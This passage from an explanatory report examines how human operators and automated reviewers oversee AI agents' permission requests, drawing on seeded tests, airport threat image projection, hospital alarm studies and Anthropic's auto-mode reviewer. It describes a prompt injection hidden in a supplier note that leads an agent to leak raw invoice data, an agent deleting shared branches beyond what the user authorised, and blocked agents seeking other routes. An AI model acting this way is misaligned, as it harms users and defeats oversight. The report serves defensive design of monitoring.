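| Harmful actions that run, if expiry lets the action proceed | 4.7 | 4.8 |

If expired requests are blocked, the target almost triples the number of harmful actions that run, because the operator approves requests without reading them instead of letting them expire. If expired requests proceed, the target makes almost no difference to safety, but it changes who appears responsible, since the log now contains a person's approval for 247 actions that nobody examined.

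A target for speed or for opening alerts would have much the same effect. If the Houston hospital had required clinicians to open every alert, they would have clicked on 196 more alerts about patients who were already receiving care. The requirement would not have helped the 71 patients whose alerts were opened without any follow-up.

Targets are less harmful when operators have time to spare and are putting requests off. They also work better if they measure something closer to the desired result. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping an alert on the screen until the clinician signs it and states what action they took. This requires more than a click, but the "will monitor" reasons given for overriding drug alerts show that a written statement doesn't guarantee action either.

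### Rates as a warning of overload

Response and expiry rates are still worth collecting because they change quickly when a queue is in trouble. Suppose a team receives 300 requests a week, of which 1% are harmful. Three or so harmful requests a week are far too few to show whether the catch rate has changed. But if the expiry rate rises from 5% to 15%, weekly expiries rise from about 15 to 45. Expiries tend to cluster, so one bad afternoon could account for some of the increase, but a few weeks of data would usually show whether the rise has lasted.

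After such a rise, the manager should examine the queue before questioning the operator. The manager can check whether arrivals have increased, a colleague has left or a new type of request takes longer to judge. In Houston, the share of unopened alerts was a poor guide to which patients had been neglected, but breaking it down by recipient drew attention to trainees who were rarely in the clinic and to alerts with two recipients. The hospital could fix both problems without deciding whether any doctor was careless.

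When the default is to proceed, the expiry rate also measures how often oversight failed, whatever the cause. If 15% of requests expire, then 15% of the actions that were supposed to wait for a person's decision ran without one, even if the operator worked hard all day. Managers will get more reliable figures if they hold whoever sets the load, time limits and staffing responsible for the rate, because operators will then have less reason to click through requests to lower it.

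## How can diligence be tested directly?

Ordinary records can't be used to calculate an operator's catch rate because they don't show which requests were harmful. An organisation can instead put its own harmful-looking requests in the queue and count how many the operator rejects. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used this method and could measure the group's catch rate, but each tester saw only one such request, which is far too few to judge an individual.

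### How a seeded test works

The test uses requests with a known right answer, such as dangerous commands from past incidents. The software shows one at a random moment, in the same format and with the same time limit as a real request. It records the operator's answer but never carries out the action. If the test replaced the text of a real request, the software must then show the real one, because nobody has judged it yet. It should also reveal the test straight away, or an operator who spots a command to wipe a server may start shutting systems down.

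Suppose an operator receives 60 seeded items over several weeks, rejects 45, approves five and lets ten expire unseen. The catch rate is 90%, because the operator rejected 45 of the 50 items they reviewed, but they stopped 75% of all 60 items.

An operator who rejected everything would catch every test, so the catch rate needs to be read alongside how often the operator blocks harmless requests. If nearly all real requests are harmless, the share of real requests the operator rejects is a good estimate of this.

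### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for bombs and weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff check the bag.

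Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of images. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

Screeners found 79% of the real items in the covert tests. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this larger study is important support for using TIP to compare screeners.

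The study by Buser and colleagues gives weaker support for treating threat image projection (TIP) scores as estimates of how many real threats a screener catches. Hit rates were higher on TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. Buser and colleagues also averaged TIP results from before and after each covert test, so they showed that the two scores are correlated but not that TIP scores predict later performance.

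### How many test items are enough?

An operator who catches 45 of 50 seeded items may have been lucky or unlucky. If *q* is the share caught and *n* the number of items, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 45 out of 50, this gives 79% to 96%. More items narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Items caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
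|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

Comparing two operators takes more items, because chance affects both scores. By the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each operator needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)] / (*q*₁ − *q*₂)².

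| True catch rates | Seeded items needed for each operator |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | About 60 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |

Seeded items still test diligence far better than approval rates do. When 1% of requests were harmful, approval rates could distinguish an operator who caught every harmful request from one who caught none only after about 3,800 ordinary decisions from each. A handful of seeded items would be enough to tell them apart.

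The tests also take time. Suppose an operator reviews 80 real requests a day at 3 minutes each, and the software adds two tests a day. The tests add 6 minutes to the day, and the operator needs five working weeks to complete 50 of them and 20 weeks to complete 200. By then the operator's habits may have changed. At ten tests a day, the operator would complete 200 in four weeks but spend half an hour a day on them. If the operator is already overloaded, most of that time would otherwise have gone to real requests.

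Airports face the same trade-off. Buser and colleagues split each screener's TIP results in two and checked how well the halves agreed. From this they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, making it *k* times as long raises the reliability to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, while 0.9 required 357. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual.

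Over the four years, screeners' hit rates rose until most were near the top of the scale, which made it harder to tell the screeners apart. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

### Fakes that are easy to spot

TIP images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. The share was 8% for threats projected into bags but 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray. In some of the unrealistic images, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In others, the weapon was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

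Screeners who recognise fakes by flaws in the image would get good scores without being good at finding weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much this mattered in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* by having another 83 screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find. But the researchers estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been only slightly higher, at 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

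Including uncluttered bags had a much larger effect on the measured detection rate. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of these bags, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Someone smuggling a real bomb would probably choose a cluttered bag, so a score that includes uncluttered ones overstates the screener's ability to catch real bombs.

The same could happen with permission requests. Suppose an operator catches 95% of obvious harmful commands and 50% of subtle ones. If 80% of the seeded items are obvious, the operator scores 86%. If only 20% of the real harmful commands are obvious, the true catch rate is 59%. Reporting obvious and subtle items separately avoids this problem, though with 50 seeded items, the rate for subtle ones would be based on only ten.

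Airports can make fakes more convincing by combining images of threats and bags in advance and removing the unconvincing ones, but this works only where the screener can't see the real bag. A seeded request is easier to disguise because it is only text, but an operator can still recognize it as fake if, for example, it names a folder they know doesn't exist.

Operators may also remember old tests. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues had libraries of about 1,000 threat images and replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Its hit rates rose, but the data can't show whether screeners improved or came to recognize the images. The obvious remedy is to use new items, and a company with several operators should assume that they tell each other about the tests.

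### Tests that change behaviour

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and seeded tests make harmful-looking requests more common. If 1% of the 80 daily requests in the example are harmful, adding two tests raises the harmful-looking share to about 3.4%, and adding ten raises it to 12%. This may make the operator more alert, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without tests.

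Adding tests can also improve detection, which is a benefit for most organisations. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched displays for two rare letters. Researchers then mixed in test displays, 80% of which contained the same one of the two letters. Detection of that letter on the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement did not depend on telling students whether they had been right.

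But the gain was limited to the kinds of target the tests contained. In another of the experiments, participants got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the tests. An operator who often sees seeded deletions may therefore get better at catching deletions but no better at noticing a command that leaks a password. The tests in the first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, so a couple of tests a day may help less.

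Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback also has a drawback: screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake. The researchers therefore recommend keeping covert tests with real objects, which also check hand searches. Similarly, an operator who has seen only fake dangerous commands might reject a real one as another test and never ask why the agent tried to run it.

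### Testing people without losing their trust

People who discover that their employer has secretly tried to trick them may stop trusting the queue or the employer. Announcing that tests will happen, without saying when, removes some of the deception. Airport screeners know that Threat Image Projection (TIP) monitors them, and their TIP scores still tracked their performance in covert tests.

The response to a miss probably matters as much. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low need extra training, and many airports let them resume screening only after they pass a test. Some airports also attach rewards or penalties to the scores. On a 50-item test, an operator who scores 80% may be as good as one who scores 90%, so punishing the lower scorer would often be unfair. Pooled across 20 operators, those tests give 1,000 results, which is enough to show whether the team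 misses a certain type of request and whether the prompt needs rewriting.

Simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails, shows how much a score can depend on the test. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten such campaigns sent to more than 19,000 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. About 2% clicked the link in a message about updating an Outlook password, compared with about 31% for one about a change to holiday policy. A manager who sent the first message one year and the second the next would see the click rate rise sharply even if staff were just as careful as before.

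A low click rate on a test phishing email can also come from employees who never opened it, so it doesn't show that they read carefully. The share who report the email is better evidence of attention because they have to notice something wrong to report it.

### Reviewing real decisions a second time

A second reviewer can judge a random sample of real requests without knowing what the first one decided, because people tend to agree with a decision they have already seen. This method uses no fake requests, and it can uncover kinds of harm that nobody thought to put in a test.

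Suppose the second reviewer examines 1,000 answered requests and finds seven harmful ones, six of which the first operator had rejected. The estimated catch rate is 6 out of 7, or 86%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 49% to 97%. If 1% of requests are harmful, collecting 50 harmful ones would take about 5,000 second reviews, or 250 hours at 3 minutes each, compared with two and a half hours for 50 seeded items.

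The estimate also assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes. If a prompt hides what a script does, both will approve the harmful request, which will then be missing from the calculation and make the estimated catch rate too high. A second reviewer with more time and access to the script would share fewer of the first one's blind spots, but each review would take more work.

Second review is therefore a poor way to measure how well one operator catches rare harm. It is better for finding out what the seeded items should contain and for checking whether an operator's rejections were justified.

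### Changing the load at random

Seeded tests show that an operator misses things, but not why. An organisation can investigate the cause by randomly varying working conditions. For example, it could send half of an operator's requests to a colleague on randomly chosen days and compare the operator's catch rate for seeded items on busy and quiet days. If the rate is 80% on busy days and 90% on quiet days, workload is at least part of the problem. Detecting that difference takes about 200 seeded items under each condition, so the organisation would usually have to combine results from several operators.

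Waiting limits can be tested without seeded items, because every expiry is visible. Suppose 40% of requests expire under a 10-minute limit, and the software gives a random half of all requests an hour instead. If only 5% of that half expire, the operator was probably busy or briefly away. If 38% still expire, the longer limit hardly helped, and the manager should look for long absences, requests sent to the wrong person, or neglect. The same operator handles both halves, so extra work on requests with the longer limit can delay the others. Choosing one limit at random for each day avoids most of this problem.

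These experiments also affect real requests, so deliberately overloading an operator who approves dangerous actions is unsafe. Giving operators more time or less work is usually safe if the system blocks expired requests.

### Signs of weakening review

Some organisations may prefer to watch for changes in behaviour that need no tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several signs that a person's review of an AI agent is weakening. Each also has a more innocent explanation:

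| Possible sign of weakening review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The operator has learned to recognise routine requests |
| Reviews take no longer when the agent's work is more complex | The prompt doesn't show the complexity |
| The operator disagrees with the agent less often over time | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| The operator doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The prompt already contains it |

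Mitchell and colleagues' position paper argues for these measures but does not test them, and the evidence behind them is uneven. For the fall in disagreement, they cite the New York study of doctors' reminders, in which only one of six new reminders showed the expected early decline in acceptance. The sign based on requests for information is their own new proposal. They also recommend planting known errors in the agent's output, and cite the TIP research in support. Of the measures on their list, planted errors have by far the best evidence.

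Reading time is an appealing measure of diligence because software can record it for every request. It is most convincing when it is very short. Most people take about 15 seconds to read a 60-word prompt, so an operator who approves it after one second has not read it in full. They may still have recognised it correctly, as the Australian junior doctors did with familiar alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also expect it to suffer from Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate them. An operator who knows that the company counts quick approvals can wait ten seconds before clicking.

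A company that already uses seeded items can check whether a behavioural sign, such as reading time, predicts misses in its own queue. If 20 operators each answer 50 seeded items and miss a tenth of them, the company can compare 100 misses with 900 catches. Reading time is a useful warning in that queue if operators spent much less time on the items they missed than on caught items of similar difficulty. If the times were about the same, the company has no good reason to collect them.

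## How many requests should reach a person, and in what form?

An operator who receives fewer requests can review each one more carefully, but some harmful actions will then run without anyone seeing them. The best number depends on how quickly reviews get worse as the number of requests grows, and on how well software can pick out the requests that matter.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, turns this trade-off into a calculation. Software scores the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. If the reviewer is on item number *ℓ*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

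*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items. The chance then falls to 98% on the 26th item, 50% on the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
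|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every request to the reviewer is worse because each extra item pushes later ones further back in the queue, where the reviewer is less likely to catch a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, one harmless item at the start lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points for each of up to 40 later items.

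Turan made up the fatigue curve without studying any human reviewers. He labelled the 125 actions himself, and whether an action is dangerous is partly a matter of opinion. He also had a language model label them in the roles of three kinds of reviewer. It labelled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. By his own labels, 83 of the 125 were dangerous, a far higher share than in most real queues.

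### Two earlier methods, and a gentler curve

Turan credits the main ideas to two earlier methods from a field called learning to defer, in which software decides whether to handle a case itself or pass it to a person.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method for assigning cases that takes into account how many a person has already handled. The designer sets the minimum and maximum share of cases that go to the person. In the simulations, the person's accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. On four image datasets, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different divisions of the work, was about 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the best rival method's.

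The second method, DeCCaF, gives each person a fixed workload limit instead of a fatigue curve. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method estimates each fraud analyst's chance of judging each case correctly, then assigns all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, Ben has 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. Giving case 1 to Ana because she is better at it leaves Ben with case 2, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.8. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

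Neither method was tested on working reviewers, but Zhang and colleagues compare their curves with data from radiologists. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell 12 percentage points, from 78% to 66%, over 100 consecutive mammograms, whereas Turan's reviewer loses 80 points over 40 items.

The difference greatly affects how many requests to send. Suppose one of 125 requests is harmful, and the software sends a reviewer the ones it scores as riskiest. An accurate program has a 70% chance of ranking the harmful request in the top 25, a 90% chance for the top 50 and a 97% chance for the top 80. The table shows the chance that the reviewer catches it. The last column assumes that the radiologists' decline continues in a straight line.

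| Requests sent | Random ranking, Turan's curve | Skilled ranking, Turan's curve | Skilled ranking, radiologists' decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 70% | 54% |
| 50 | 35% | 78% | 67% |
| 80 | 41% | 63% | 71% |
| 125 | 48% | 48% | 70% |

If the software ranks requests at random, it is best to send the reviewer all of them, because even a tired reviewer catches some harmful requests and any harmful request that isn't sent will run. If it ranks them well, sending 50 is much better than sending all 125 under Turan's steep curve, but sending 80 and sending 125 are almost equally good under the radiologists' gentler decline.

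Fatigue justifies sending fewer requests only if the software is also good at recognising the harmless ones. Nobody seems to have measured the fatigue curve for people approving an agent's actions, and until someone does, a precise figure such as 64% has little practical meaning.

### Cutting alarms on hospital wards

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies in which hospitals tried out ways of reducing alarms with real staff and patients. Only five of the studies checked whether patients were still safe.

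| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients instead of 2% |
| Disposable lead wires (randomised trial) | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals | No adverse outcomes |
| Wider limits and new priority levels on a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
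| Several changes on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient-day | No missed sudden deteriorations |
| Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient-day, no earlier count | Rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Wider limits and new priority levels on another unit | 43% fewer | Not measured |
| New electrodes every day | 46% fewer | Not measured |
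| Delayed alarms sent to nurses' pagers | Downward trend, no statistical test | Not measured |

The oxygen trial shows that counting alarms is not enough to judge a change in alarm settings. Lowering the limit greatly reduced alarms, but four more patients in every hundred had a prolonged spell of low oxygen, presumably because an alarm at the higher limit would have prompted someone to act. The same researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed a similar number of alarms, but staff would have learned of sudden, severe drops later.

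Better wires prevent false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. An agent's designers could similarly give it a sandbox where a mistaken deletion does no damage, so that it has less reason to ask for approval.

Finding no adverse outcomes is limited evidence of safety when those outcomes are rare. If 300 patients go through a study without a missed emergency, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as 1%. Several of the studies also involved many changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped.

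### Removing overlaps and repeats

Some items can be removed because another item already covers them. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, tried this in a 20-bed intensive care unit. They switched off several alarms for particular patterns of extra heartbeats and relied on one alarm for the total number of extra heartbeats, which they made more sensitive. They also delayed the oxygen alarm by 10 seconds, adjusted other settings and retrained the nurses.

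Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient-day. Almost all of the drop came from alarm types that the team had switched off. Eight of those types together fell from about 27 per patient-day to fewer than one, while all other alarms fell only from about 61 to 59.

Sowan and colleagues surveyed 24 of the nurses before and after the changes, and no more than six changed their answer to any question. Nearly all still found nuisance alarms frequent and disruptive to care, and half wanted more training on the monitors. The title calls the changes insufficient partly because of these answers. But 59 alarms per patient-day is still a lot, and the unit had moved to a new building and received new monitors shortly before, so the survey is a weak test of whether larger cuts would help. The pilot did not measure missed emergencies or response times.

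Repeated reminders are another obvious candidate for removal. In the New York study of doctors' reminders described earlier, clinicians who had dismissed a reminder went on to dismiss 87.9% of its repeats. If a hospital stopped showing those repeats, it would lose roughly one accepted reminder for every eight it removed. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the accepted reminders were for, which the study did not examine.

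A standing permission lets an AI agent repeat an action without asking each time. AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It also advises either excluding high-risk actions or requiring periodic reconfirmation for them. Under this advice, a permission could cover running one project's tests, but not running arbitrary Python scripts. The guidance is sensible, but AWS does not report testing how much harm narrow permissions let through compared with broad ones.

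Software can also merge several requests into one, such as a single prompt for six related file edits. This saves five interruptions, but the operator has to read more before answering, and one approval covers six edits, any of which could do harm. The hospital studies above did not test anything comparable.

### Severity tiers

A queue can keep all its alerts but interrupt people only for the most serious ones. The best-known evidence comes from a 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues, who compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not.

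A rate of exactly 100% is suspicious because the first hospital's software may not have allowed doctors to override those alerts, in which case the rate would be due to that restriction rather than better attention. The hospitals may also have differed in their doctors and patients. The comparison counted accepted alerts, so it could not show whether fewer patients came to harm.

A later trial in intensive care is more convincing. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes how several units showed doctors only the interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations given fell by 12% to 14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often monitored the high-risk combinations properly. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*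 (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) appears to be the protocol for this trial. It planned for intensive care units to switch to the new alerts one after another in random order, which separates the effect of the alerts from general differences between hospitals.

This trial counted events that matter to patients, and it is the best evidence here that showing fewer alerts can make people respond better to the important ones. Its main outcome covers only combinations the designers had already classed as high-risk, so it would leave out a combination that was dangerous for a particular patient but whose alert was hidden.

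Someone also has to decide where the tiers begin and end. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no agreement on how many levels of severity to use or what to call them. The experts it consulted thought severity should depend on the patient and on the benefit of the drugs, but the companies that compile interaction lists do not know the patient. A list of important agent actions has the same weakness, because deleting a folder may be trivial in one project and disastrous in another.

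### Prompts that explain the consequences

The operator also needs enough information to judge the requests that remain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the operator no reason to refuse.

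The researchers tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
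| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the fourth version, the volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. They still had to compare this with the user's instruction, because the text did not label the action a violation.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last change, which only rearranged the information, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the rearranged version or the full history.

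This study did count missed harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that were rejected. When harm is rare, people reject more harmless requests for each harmful one they stop. If the rates in the table held for 1,000 requests of which 10 were harmful, switching from the first prompt to the fourth would stop about three more harmful actions and reject about 58 more harmless ones. Each decision would also take twice as long, so an overloaded operator could not keep up without receiving fewer requests. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an operator who sees one harmful request in a hundred.

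The volunteers saw correct consequence statements written by the researchers, but in real use software has to work them out. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring program flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to decide on the other six. When the records of the agent's actions were incomplete, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the records were complete. A missed violation would leave the operator with a prompt that looks clear but omits the danger. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing how people respond to such prompts, but they did not test this themselves.

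Recommendations also differ on whether a prompt should include the agent's own explanation. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. Hossain and colleagues take every fact in the prompt from a record of what the agent did, because a compromised agent may describe its actions misleadingly. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Human reviewers may react differently, but a safe compromise is to show the recorded facts first and label the explanation as the agent's own.

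### Software as the first reviewer

The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode goes further than any of these changes because it makes most decisions without a person. Anthropic's engineering account describes how it works.

A language model checks every action except the exempt file searches and project edits, and it sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own words so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also leaves out files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

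The reviewer checks whether the user authorised the specific action. In one example from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent tried to delete a whole set of them from the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

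The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons through the case before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
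| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

These tests counted missed dangerous actions as well as false blocks. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the harmless actions came from its own employees.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users would often be better placed to decide such cases, since they know what they meant.

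That suggests sending the flagged actions to a person instead of to the second stage. Out of 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the first stage would flag about 84 harmless actions and 9.3 dangerous ones. The second stage would block 8.3 of those 9.3, so a person reviewing all 93 flagged actions would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous ones to do as well. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, although users judging actions against their own intentions might do much better.

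A blocked agent is told why and usually finds another way, so a false block tends to result in one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. If the agent is running without a screen and there is nobody to ask, the session ends instead.

Auto mode also cancels the user's broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic says someone who carefully checks every action may be worse off with auto mode.

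### A second person before the deadline

Passing a request on only after it has expired wastes time that a second reviewer could have used. In the earlier burst of ten 3-minute requests, one operator could start only four before the 10-minute limit. If a colleague joins after 5 minutes, the colleague can start two more before the deadline, and four expire. If the colleague joins at once, the two of them can start eight.

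The calculation assumes that the colleague is free. The closest thing to a test in hospitals is a pager study in the review by Paine and colleagues, but it counted only alarms, so it can't show whether a second notification brought anyone to the bedside sooner. AWS also gives no results to support its advice on escalation.

In the Houston study, scan alerts sent to two clinicians went unopened twice as often as those sent to one. Software should therefore transfer the request to the second reviewer rather than copy it, and tell them that they are now responsible for it.

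### Redesigning one queue

The operator in the earlier example receives 30 requests an hour from several agents, or 240 in an eight-hour day. Each takes 3 minutes to review and expires after 10. Twenty-four requests a day are important because they affect customers, delete data permanently or send information outside the company. About 36% of all requests expire and are blocked.

In the new design, an automated reviewer like Anthropic's checks every action first. The 216 routine actions run if it clears them. The 24 important ones also need the operator's approval. The approval prompt quotes the user's instruction and shows the exact action, where the data came from and what will happen to it. The operator spends 5 minutes on each request, or two hours a day. The time limit rises to 30 minutes, and a request still unanswered after 15 moves to a named colleague. Even without the colleague,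 only about 0.2% of requests would expire while the operator is present.

Suppose that 24 of the 2,400 requests in ten working days are harmful, and 16 of those are among the important ones. The operator catches half of the harmful requests they review, before and after the change. The automated reviewer misses 17% and wrongly blocks 0.4%.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run in ten days | Harmless requests blocked by expiry or software |
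|---|---|---|
| Old queue | 7.7 | 855 |
| Software checks routine actions, operator checks important ones | 9.4 | About 9 |
| Software checks everything, operator also checks important ones | 2.7 to 4.1 | About 10 |

In the second row, the operator receives only the important requests. This would save a great deal of work, but more harm would get through than before, because the old queue blocked a third of all requests unread. Letting the software check the important requests too solves this problem.

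The lower figure in the last row assumes that the operator catches half of the harmful requests the software missed, and the higher figure assumes that they catch none. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the commands that its classifier let through, so the higher figure may be closer. If the software missed 30% of harmful actions, which 52 test cases cannot rule out, between 4.8 and 7.2 of them would run.

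The operator's 20 hours of review over the ten days may therefore prevent only one or two harmful actions. At a catch rate of 50%, the review saves more time than it takes if an average harmful action would need more than about 15 hours to repair. At 5%, the threshold rises to nearly 150 hours. A company might reasonably accept either trade-off to protect its customers' data, but it should find out which one applies.

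Only about 1.2% of the requests that the software passes to the operator are harmful, so the operator may stop expecting any. Adding two simulated harmful requests a day would counter this and measure what share the operator catches. Someone should also check a random sample of the actions that ran automatically.

| Choice | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks every action first | Anthropic measured the errors of its own reviewer | That the error rates would be similar in this company |
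| Only important requests reach the operator | The intensive care trial found fewer high-risk drug combinations with fewer alerts | That this carries over to agents, and which actions count as important |
| The prompt shows the instruction, the action and the source of the data | Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they had this information | That it still helps when harm is rare |
| The prompt states the consequence | The estimated benefit is uncertain | That it is worth the effort of building the monitor |
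| Requests expire after 30 minutes and are then blocked | Queueing calculations | That a 30-minute delay is acceptable |
| A colleague takes over after 15 minutes | The Houston data favour a single owner | The timing, which nobody has tested |
| The operator reviews 24 requests a day | None | The number itself, until someone measures how quickly reviewers tire |

The company could first introduce the new design for a randomly chosen half of its agents and keep the old queue for the rest. This would be a fair comparison if the company counted the harmful actions that ran under each design as well as the requests it no longer sends.
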